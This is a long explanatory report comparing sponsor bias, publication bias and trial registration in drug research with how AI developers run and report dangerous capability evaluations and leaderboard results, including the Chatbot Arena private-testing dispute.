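# Sponsor-Funded Clinical Trials, Publication Bias and Trial Registration as Precedents for AI Evaluation

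## How companies test drugs and AI models

A clinical trial is an experiment in people that tests whether a medical treatment works and what harm it does. The trial's sponsor is the company or institution that starts it, takes responsibility for it and usually pays for it. For a new drug, the sponsor is typically the company that hopes to sell it. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) rely largely on evidence produced by that company when they judge whether the drug may go on sale.

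AI developers work under a similar arrangement. Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. The developer usually designs, runs and pays for the test, and interprets the result. The same conflict of interest has existed in medicine for decades. Medical researchers have measured the bias it causes, and lawmakers and journals have built safeguards against it. AI researchers now propose borrowing some of those safeguards.

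### A drug from laboratory to approval

A new drug starts in laboratory and animal studies. To test it in people in the United States, the sponsor must first send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal data, manufacturing details and the study's written plan, called the protocol. The protocol sets out who may take part, how many people the trial needs, what dose they get, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can stop a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, but they rarely do, and they give companies wide latitude in designing trials.

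Testing in people then runs through three phases. Phase 1 takes several months and 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and shows how much of the drug a body can tolerate. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and up to two years. It yields more data on side effects and some early signs of benefit, but it is too small to settle whether the drug works. That is the job of phase 3, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. By the FDA's figures about 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% of those get past phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder get past phase 3. Multiplied together, the shares leave six or seven drugs out of every hundred that started. (Phase 4 trials come after approval.)

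Four design choices matter most in a phase 3 trial. Randomisation assigns patients to the new drug or the alternative by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The comparator is what the other patients get, either a placebo or an existing treatment. Blinding keeps patients, doctors or both from knowing who is getting which treatment, because that knowledge can bias what they report. The primary outcome is the one measurement, chosen in advance, that determines whether the trial succeeds, such as deaths within two years or the change in a blood test.

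Each of these choices gives the sponsor some room to favor its own drug. A weak comparator makes a new drug look better than it is, and critics have faulted the FDA for letting manufacturers test new drugs against ones that American patients no longer take. Two FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), concede this in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They also estimate that a single pivotal trial, the kind that decides an approval, costs $30 million to $150 million, so a company that reaches this stage has a lot at stake in one result.

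Sponsors seldom treat patients themselves. Companies usually contract academic investigators to find, recruit and look after patients, according to *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*. Much of the remaining work goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for a fee. *Partnerships and Collaborations* notes that their clients include universities, hospitals and governments as well as drug companies. Contract research organisations took part in 90% of the 513 studies, most of them industry-sponsored, in the Italian sample used in *Validation of the Ontario Protocol Assessment Level (OPAL) Tool*.

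Drug companies often keep control of trial data even when they hire outsiders to see the patients. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, an older study of trials published in *The Lancet*, found that the sponsor often entered, stored and owned the data, and that the academic authors rarely analysed them independently. The pattern has continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among the 600 most-cited trials of that period, industry employees were rarely first author but were often the only people who had analysed the results.

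Industry has also funded a growing share of the studies of newly approved drugs. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, traced 6,763 registered studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. Industry funded 44.6% of the studies behind the 2016 approvals and 80.4% of those behind the 2024 approvals, though the share dipped to 42.2% in 2020. These figures include all registered studies of each drug, including academic ones, not just the trials that the FDA relied on.

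If phase 3 goes well, the sponsor applies for approval. In the United States, it submits a new drug application to the FDA or, for products such as vaccines and antibodies, a biologics license application. The application includes a clinical study report for each trial, which can run to thousands of pages, and FDA physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists review it. In the European Union, the sponsor submits a comparable application to the EMA, whose scientific committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the formal decision.

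For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials. Narayan and colleagues found that 69.4% of the drugs approved in 2024, before the policy changed, were approved on the basis of a single trial. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the default. That June the FDA set out the details in draft guidance, which the law firm King & Spalding summarised in *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026).

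### Reading a result

The rest of this report uses three statistical terms. The effect size is how much the groups differ. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured effect, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial.

Suppose 100 of 500 patients on placebo have a heart attack, against 75 of 500 on the drug. The effect size is 5 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 9.7 points, and the p-value is about 0.04. By convention, researchers call a result with a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant, so this trial succeeds. If each group had only 100 patients and the percentages stayed the same, the interval would run from about 5 points worse to 15 points better, and the trial would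 fail even though the drug was the same. Its null result (no significant difference found) would be poor evidence that the drug has no effect, because the trial was too small to detect the drug's effect.

The 0.05 convention guards against the opposite mistake, approving a drug that does nothing. Half of that 5% covers chance results in the drug's favor, so if companies put 10,000 inert substances through one trial each, 250 would appear to work. Prasad and Makary calculate that requiring a second success cuts the number to 6. They argue that knowledge of how a drug acts in the body can now provide part of that protection, and that no number of trials can fix a bad design. The second point is hard to dispute, because repeating a trial guards against chance results but two trials with the same weak comparator share the same bias.

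### A model from threshold to system card

To design a dangerous capability evaluation, staff and outside experts first work out who might attack, how, and which step an AI model could make easier. From this the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Several large developers publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the industry's own association, gives a typical threshold: the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction.

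No developer can test that directly, so evaluators build proxy tasks. The least demanding approach compares the new model with an older one on standard question sets. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model already judged safe, the developer may stop there. Otherwise evaluators can test for a particular bottleneck, such as the hands-on laboratory skill that a novice lacks. The most demanding approach simulates a long stretch of the attack. One example is the uplift study, the design closest to a randomised trial, in which some novices attempt the steps with the model, others attempt them without it, and the evaluators measure the difference.

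The results of uplift studies also depend heavily on which outcome they measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two such studies. In one, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the work in a real laboratory, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the steps. The second result doesn't rule out an effect on practical work, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

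Once the tasks exist, the evaluators try to get the model to do its best at them by using prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. They often use a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still know the answer. Then they score the attempts, automatically or with expert graders, and the company decides what the scores mean.

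Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators using this procedure assume a model lacks the dangerous ability, and is safe to release, if they cannot get it to perform well on the proxy tasks. That assumption fails if the tasks were the wrong ones, or if someone more skilled or more patient could have gotten the model to perform better.

The developer reports the outcome in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. Both names refer to the same model, which is open to everybody as Fable, with extra safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had reached CB-1, at which a model can meaningfully help a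 person with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, at which a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators also tested versions of the model, and the company says that it took their findings into account in its decisions.

In one test of Anthropic's next model, released in November 2026, teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model's help. Bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) were one of the subjects. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Partly on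 this evidence, Anthropic again judged that its model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it. A drug trial's protocol is supposed to set the equivalent threshold before the first patient enrols.

| | Drug trial | Dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the drug work, and what harm does it do? | Has the model reached a capability threshold? |
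| Plan | Protocol, which the regulator sees first | Published framework; detailed test plan usually internal |
| Comparison | Placebo or existing treatment | Older model, expert score, or people without the model |
| Who runs it | Sponsor, contract research organisation, hospital doctors | Mostly the developer's staff, some outside testers |
| Who pays | Usually the drug company | Usually the developer |
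| Who decides | Regulator | Developer |
| Public account | Registry entry, journal article | System card |
| Result the company tends to want | Benefit found, no harm found | No dangerous capability found |

### Which answer the company wants

The last row of the table matters most for judging how far the medical record applies to AI. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues compare AI developers' wish for good results to a drug company's wish to show that its drug works. They list ways a developer could make its product look better, such as publishing only the tests on which it did well or comparing it only with weaker rivals. They also complain that recent system cards give little information on why the developer chose the tests it reports, or whether it ran others.

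Tests of coding or mathematics closely resemble sponsor-funded drug trials, since a high score helps to sell the model. In tests of danger, a developer may prefer a null result, because a high score can oblige it to add safeguards that make the model less useful or restrict who can use it. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests about computer security along with the harmful ones, and it restricts the less guarded version to approved customers.

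Careless work tends to hurt a drug company testing for benefit, because missed doses and sloppy measurements can hide a real effect and make the trial fail. But it tends to help a developer testing an AI model for danger, because weak prompts, too few attempts or a badly chosen task all lower the score, which is the result the developer wants. The usual threshold for statistical significance does little to prevent missed hazards, because it was designed to prevent false findings of benefit.

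Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is therefore more like testing a drug for side effects than testing whether it works. In both cases the company gains if the test finds nothing, and a small or short drug trial often finds nothing. Phase 1 and 2 trials can miss less common harms for this reason. Carro and colleagues mention buried evidence of side effects alongside buried evidence that drugs did not work, but the side effects are the closer parallel to dangerous capabilities.

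Developers tend to favor a null result, but not always. They have reputations to protect, they may be liable for what their models do, and in some fields a frightening ability is also a selling point. Anthropic describes the same model as its strongest yet in cybersecurity and sells a security product built on it. It also accepted the CB-1 finding and the safeguards that go with it.

Still, one entry in Anthropic's September system card shows the company's discretion in interpreting results. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. These criticisms are fair, but they would have been equally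 fair if the score had been low, and readers of the system card can't know whether Anthropic would have raised them then.

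## Why company-funded trials look more favourable

A single judgement, such as Anthropic's reading of one manipulation test, can't show whether a company tends to reach the conclusions it prefers. Medicine has enough trials, paid for by enough different parties, to measure that tendency on average.

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. They pooled the comparisons as risk ratios, which here means the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

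Industry studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). They drew favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 63 or 64 of every 100 industry studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

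The review's evidence on harms is inconclusive. The ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. Industry studies might therefore report reassuring safety results about a third less often than other studies, or nearly three times as often.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-funded and other studies in how investigators generated the random sequence, whether they could foresee the next patient's group, how completely they followed patients up, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Industry studies more often had adequate blinding (1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50). The reviewers conclude that the standard checklists for risk of bias miss whatever makes industry results more favourable. That is plausible, because the checklists don't assess the trial's question, including whether the comparator was a serious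 rival, or whether the company has an unpublished trial of the same drug.

### The same drugs under different funders

The gap could arise without any cheating if companies test better drugs. A company pays for a large trial when it expects to succeed, while a university may test an old or doubtful drug. A review that pools studies of many different products can't rule out this explanation.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor also did better in one of the three trials that had other funding. All 17 trials were randomised and double-blind.

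Oostrom's full sample of published work contains 509 trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment groups. Trials of paroxetine against placebo give a simple example of her method. For antidepressants, she counts a patient as responding if their depression score falls by at least half. In trials with the manufacturer's involvement, 47% of patients responded on paroxetine and 31% on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without it, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, a gap of 2 points. The difference between those gaps, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for that pair.

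To combine all the pairs, Oostrom converted the results to standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary across the sample. A drug scored 0.17 standard deviations better when its own manufacturer or marketer was involved, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35 over the weakest group in the trial. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, against a base rate of 24%.

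Oostrom checked several other explanations. Companies tend to test a drug early in its life. Lucky results may have carried the drug to approval, in which case later trials would disappoint whoever paid for them. Adjusting for the years since approval lowered the estimate to 0.14, so this kind of luck can explain only a little. Academics might also run weaker trials that fail to detect real benefits. But when Oostrom used only company-funded trials, comparing one firm's tests of a pair of drugs with a rival firm's, the effect grew to 0.25 on a base of 0.30, compared with 0.16 on a base of 0.41 when she compared companies with governments and universities. One would expect larger differences between rivals if each firm's trials tilt towards its own product.

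The innocent explanation is still partly right. Oostrom finds that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs, which inflates comparisons like Cochrane's that mix different drugs. But this doesn't explain the gap that remains when the drugs are the same. Her evidence comes from one area of medicine, where a psychiatrist or psychologist scores the patient's condition by observation. Most of it concerns antidepressants. For antipsychotics alone, the sample was too small to distinguish the effect from zero.

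### Before the trial or after it

A company can make its drug look better by designing a trial to suit it or by choosing which results to publish. Oostrom tried to measure how much each contributes.

To test whether design explained the effect, she compared trials of the same pair on dose, length, number of patients, and the patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate. Company trials happened about four years earlier and had slightly older patients. She found no other significant differences, and adjusting for all these features only reduced the effect from 0.17 to 0.16. She then worked out which features are associated with good results for each drug and checked whether companies chose the ones that help their own. This explained about 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still explain a substantial part of the effect. Her data also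 didn't include some features, such as how closely staff watched the patients or how willing the patients were to keep taking the pills.

To study how results affected publication, she added 77 trials that had never appeared in a journal but whose results researchers had obtained from regulators, registries and companies. Good results made publication much more likely for sponsored drugs but were only weakly linked to publication for unsponsored ones.

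Adding each of those trials to the sample once cut the sponsorship effect by 20%, but there must be other unpublished trials that nobody has found. Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Her sample held results for only 23% of them, which suggests that about four trials took place for every one in her sample. When she counted each known unpublished trial four times, the effect fell by about half. When she assumed that there were four trials for every one in the whole sample, and that all the missing ones resembled the known unpublished ones, she counted each unpublished trial 19 times and the effect fell by about 90%. She describes the exercise as back-of-the-envelope.

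So publication appears to matter more than any design feature she could observe, but its share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all. The rest might come from unobserved design choices, further hidden trials, errors or manipulation in the data, or noise. (Oostrom also finds a smaller effect after journals began to require registration in 2005, which bears on a later section.)

### Trials that never reach print

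Oostrom had to guess at the missing trials, but the FDA's files make most of that guessing unnecessary for drugs that reached the American market. A company's application must include the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Because the FDA already has the protocols, the company can't hide a trial or change what the trial was supposed to measure.

In 2008, Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about them. Of the published trials, 94% appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of all 74 were positive.

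*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of them positive, and all 15 of those appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven appeared as negative, six never appeared, and two appeared in an article that presented them as a success.

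One of the four drugs, vilazodone, had seven trials in the FDA's files. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals, so a doctor who searched the literature would have found none of the five negative ones.

Effect sizes in this work are the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of individual patients' scores, a different unit from Oostrom's. The table compares the two generations of drugs.

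| | 12 older antidepressants | 4 newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Median patients per trial | about 148 | about 440 |
| Negative trials reported as negative | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The problem had shrunk by about half on either measure. The figure of 0.05 depends on which doses the analysis includes. When Turner and colleagues kept only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the files and the journals both gave 0.33 for the newer drugs and the inflation disappeared. The problem was also concentrated in two of the four drugs. The companies had published every trial in line with the FDA's verdict for the other two, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, which were approved in 2013.

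### How selection inflates an average

Selective publication can produce a badly wrong average from trials that are all accurate. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.20 on Turner's scale and many teams test it, each in a trial with about 180 patients divided equally between drug and placebo. Each trial would have a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its result, of 0.15. To be statistically significant, a result must be at least 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.29. That is well above the true effect, so only the trials that overestimate it enough by chance, about 27% of them, would reach significance.

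If journals publish only those trials, the average published effect is the true effect plus the average luck of the winners. For a bell-shaped spread of errors, trials that clear this bar overshoot the truth by 1.235 standard errors on average:

0.20 + (1.235 × 0.15) ≈ 0.39

Readers would think the drug is almost twice as good as it is. This can happen without any investigator falsifying anything, and a reviewer who applied a checklist to the published trials would find nothing wrong with them.

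Publishing more of the failures reduces the bias. If a third of the unsuccessful trials were also published, the published average would drop to about 0.26. Larger trials also reduce the bias, even if every failure remains unpublished. With four times as many patients, the standard error halves, about three-quarters of trials succeed, and the published average is 0.23.

The median trial of newer antidepressants was three times as large as that of older ones, so some of the fall in inflation from 0.10 to 0.05 may reflect bigger trials rather than more honest reporting. The share of negative trials that companies reported as negative rose from 11% to 47%, which is better evidence that they changed their behaviour.

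### Spin

A company can also publish a disappointing trial but make the result look better than the planned analysis supports. Researchers call this spin, and it can come from the wording, the emphasis or the choice of analysis.

The two negative trials that were published as a success were of this kind. In both, desvenlafaxine, a successor to Effexor, failed to beat placebo on the planned analysis. The only article about them combined their data and reported a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues also pooled the two trials, using the results as the FDA had reported them, and found no significant effect (0.10, interval −0.08 to 0.28). The extra statistical power from combining trials therefore doesn't explain the change by itself.

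A different way of handling patients who dropped out made the result significant. The planned analysis carried each dropout's last score forward to the end of the trial, while the article used a statistical model that estimates the missing scores from the rest of the data. Many statisticians prefer the second approach, and the article would have been unobjectionable if the protocols had named that approach as the primary analysis. The abstract and the opening of the results section gave the significant finding. The separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results and did not appear in the abstract.

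The Cochrane review gives a rough measure of how common spin is. In industry-sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results 0.83 times as often as in other studies (interval 0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). If they agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones. Anyone who reads only the end of an abstract is relying on the conclusions, where this gap appears.

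### Weak comparators

A trial can be well run, fully published and fairly described, and still mislead because it compared the new drug with a weak alternative. Oostrom found that sponsors tend to test their drugs against less effective alternatives. Her main estimate excludes this effect, because she compares only trials that used the same alternative, but the effect adds to the advantage that company drugs have in the literature as a whole.

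Placebo is the easiest comparator to beat, but companies don't always choose it to make their drug look better. The FDA recommends testing new antidepressants against both placebo and a standard treatment, because a comparison with placebo shows whether the drug works at all. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know how they compare with each other, and even many placebo trials won't show that.

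When a trial tests a competing treatment, the sponsor can choose conditions that put that treatment at a disadvantage. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996 a review without industry funding concluded that it worked better than placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found it ineffective in major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's advocates did not claim it worked in such cases. Among other criticisms, the trial's investigators said that earlier studies had used inadequate doses of the standard drugs. Both complaints may be correct, and each side could have answered its own question accurately and still left the public with the wrong impression.

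AI developers also choose their comparators, usually rival models whose scores they print beside the new model's. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer had rerun the rival models under a single test setup in only eight of them. Twenty-two copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, which may have used different test conditions. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a developer may be unable to run a competitor's model. But unless the copied scores are marked, readers can't tell whether a lead comes from the model or from the test conditions. Only eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

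### Private versions on a public leaderboard

The best-measured AI parallel to selective publication comes from the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena). A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the matchups between them. AI companies advertise high places on the resulting leaderboard.

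*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and then published only one score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

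The statistics resemble those of the drug example, except that the filter is the highest score instead of a significance threshold. If 27 versions are equally good and chance affects each score separately, the best of them will on average score about two standard errors above its true level. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of chance by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model on the live site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

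LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who keeps the higher score benefits from that noise. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024.

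LMArena's objection to the size of the gain is stronger. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation and state it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that such estimates depend on the assumed spread between versions, and that the researchers chose that spread arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

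Later work mostly supports the operator on this point. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 real contests to see how many points a developer would gain from noise alone by keeping the best of 27 versions. With a median of 163 contests per model, the gain was 45 points. At 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the public leaderboard, the gain would be about 10 points. That would raise a model's chance of winning a contest from 50% to a little over 51%, which can change the order of closely matched models but is too small to make a poor one look excellent.

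Developers can also exploit real differences between versions, by choosing the one that best suits the site's voters. LMArena defends this on the grounds that a good test should help developers find their best model, but that defence works only if the public then gets the same model. Meta got its Llama 4 ranking with a version tuned to please human voters and released a different one. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

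Private testing also gives developers training data, an advantage with no obvious counterpart in a drug trial. Each version on the site collects visitors' requests, which the developer can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

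Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three. The operator chose a milder remedy. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) issued that May, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena would mark its score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Under the more recent policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, however many versions the developer tested. Developers may still test several versions, and Arena still shares the private results only with them.

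Fresh votes on a leaderboard, like a repeat trial of a drug, gradually remove the effect of luck from the winner's result, but they don't reveal how many losing versions the developer tested. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) partly fills this gap by calculating how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. The answer depends on how alike the versions are, because near-copies tend to make the same mistakes and so give a developer fewer separate chances at a lucky score. In the paper's illustrations, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts.

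Yang and Chen also applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that hidden versions were a secondary problem there. They checked 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it, and 391 lacked statistical support even assuming the developer had tested only one version.

A leaderboard can overstate the winner's performance even if every developer enters a single model and hides nothing, because the top model is usually in first place partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

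Nobody has yet done for AI what Turner's group did for antidepressants, because no regulator holds a file of every test the developers ran, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AI forecasting, cites earlier research in which third-party evaluations often gave substantially lower scores than the developers had reported. It also reports that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

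*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for this bias more systematically, by comparing how capable models looked on nine benchmarks for which leading developers had published scores and ten for which they had not. If developers were training for the tests they publicise, or reporting only the flattering ones, models should look stronger on the first set, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison had little power to detect a modest bias because it used only 19 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as publicised if any one of eight developers had ever reported a score on it.

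## Rules for registering trials and reporting results

Turner's group could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA already had a list of them. A trial registry is a public database of this kind, in which a sponsor records that a trial exists and what it will measure, ideally before the first patient joins. Results reporting is a separate duty to post the findings in the registry by a deadline, whatever they show. Medical journals made registration normal within months in 2005. Lawmakers have been trying to make results reporting normal since 2007, with less success.

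### Twenty years of voluntary registries

*Clinical Trial Registration*, a short history on Springer Nature's research blog, dates the movement for registration to the 1980s, when researchers such as Robert John Simes and Kay Dickersin showed how selective reporting distorts judgements about treatments. In 1986 Simes compared published trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer with trials that investigators had entered in a cancer registry at the outset. The published trials, taken together, favoured a combination of drugs over a single drug, but the registered trials showed no significant difference.

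Patients with cancer and HIV also lobbied for registries, mainly to find trials they could join. Through the 1990s these efforts remained scattered and voluntary. In 1997 the US Congress ordered a public registry of trials for serious diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 under the National Library of Medicine. But the law set no specific penalty for companies that ignored it.

A scandal over paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline sold in the United States as Paxil, gave the movement its momentum. In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued the company for fraud. He alleged that it had run at least five trials of the drug in children and adolescents, published only one, and held back results that showed no benefit and a possible increase in suicidal thinking. The company denied wrongdoing and settled that August. It paid $2.5 million, a trivial sum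 for a firm of its size, but it also agreed to post summaries of its trials on a public website. (In 2012 it paid $3 billion in a federal settlement that covered several drugs, including its promotion of paroxetine for children.)

A few weeks after the New York settlement, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members, who included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public registry. For trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, the sponsor had to register by the time the first patient joined. Sponsors of trials already under way had until that September to register. The staff of ClinicalTrials.gov counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October.

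### The American and European laws

Congress made registration a legal duty for many more trials in September 2007, in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA). The act also added a duty to post results, which the editors had not asked for. It left much of the detail to a regulation that the government issued only in 2016 and that took effect in January 2017. Results are normally due a year after a trial finishes, so the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracking website built at Oxford, dates the law's practical effect to January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed it.

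The government also read the law narrowly for trials that ended before the regulation took effect. Officials held that if the FDA had not yet approved the product when such a trial ended, the sponsor never had to post the results, even if approval came later. A journalist and a former FDA official sued, and in 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled in their favour.

Europe already had a trial register and guidelines that required sponsors to post results within 12 months of a trial's end, or within six for certain trials in children. These requirements applied retrospectively to older trials (Our World in Data, *Share of clinical trials in Europe that report results within a year*, 2021). The EU Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 turned the deadlines into binding law, but it did not apply until a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), was ready. CTIS opened on 31 January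 2022, became compulsory for new trials a year later, and took over the remaining ongoing trials in January 2025 (Sultani, *Updates on CTIS Programme*, 2025).

According to Clinical Trials Arena's *EU's Clinical Trials Regulation comes into full force*, sponsors now use CTIS both to apply for permission to run a trial and to register it publicly. This gives CTIS a clear advantage over the American registry, because a sponsor can't lawfully start a drug trial in the EU without registering it. In the United States, the FDA receives the application for a new drug but a different agency runs the registry, so the sponsor has to file separately with each.

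### Registering a trial, step by step

US law covers studies that assign people to a treatment, test a product that the FDA regulates, and have some link to the United States, such as an American hospital or an application to the FDA. It excludes phase 1 trials and small feasibility studies of medical devices. The editors' rule is simpler and broader. It covers any study, anywhere, that assigns people to an intervention to see how it affects their health, so it includes studies of surgery, diets and psychotherapy. The editors exempted most phase 1 trials at first but have included them since 2008.

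The company then fills in a structured form, naming the sponsor and the person or organisation legally responsible for the entry. The form describes the condition, the treatments, the number of patients, who may take part, the methods for assigning patients to treatments and for blinding, and the start and finish dates. It also lists the primary and secondary outcomes, each with its time of measurement, such as "change in systolic blood pressure from baseline to week 12". The World Health Organization sets a minimum list of items that all recognised registries must collect, so entries look much the same from one country's registry to another. Each trial gets a unique number, which journals print with the article.

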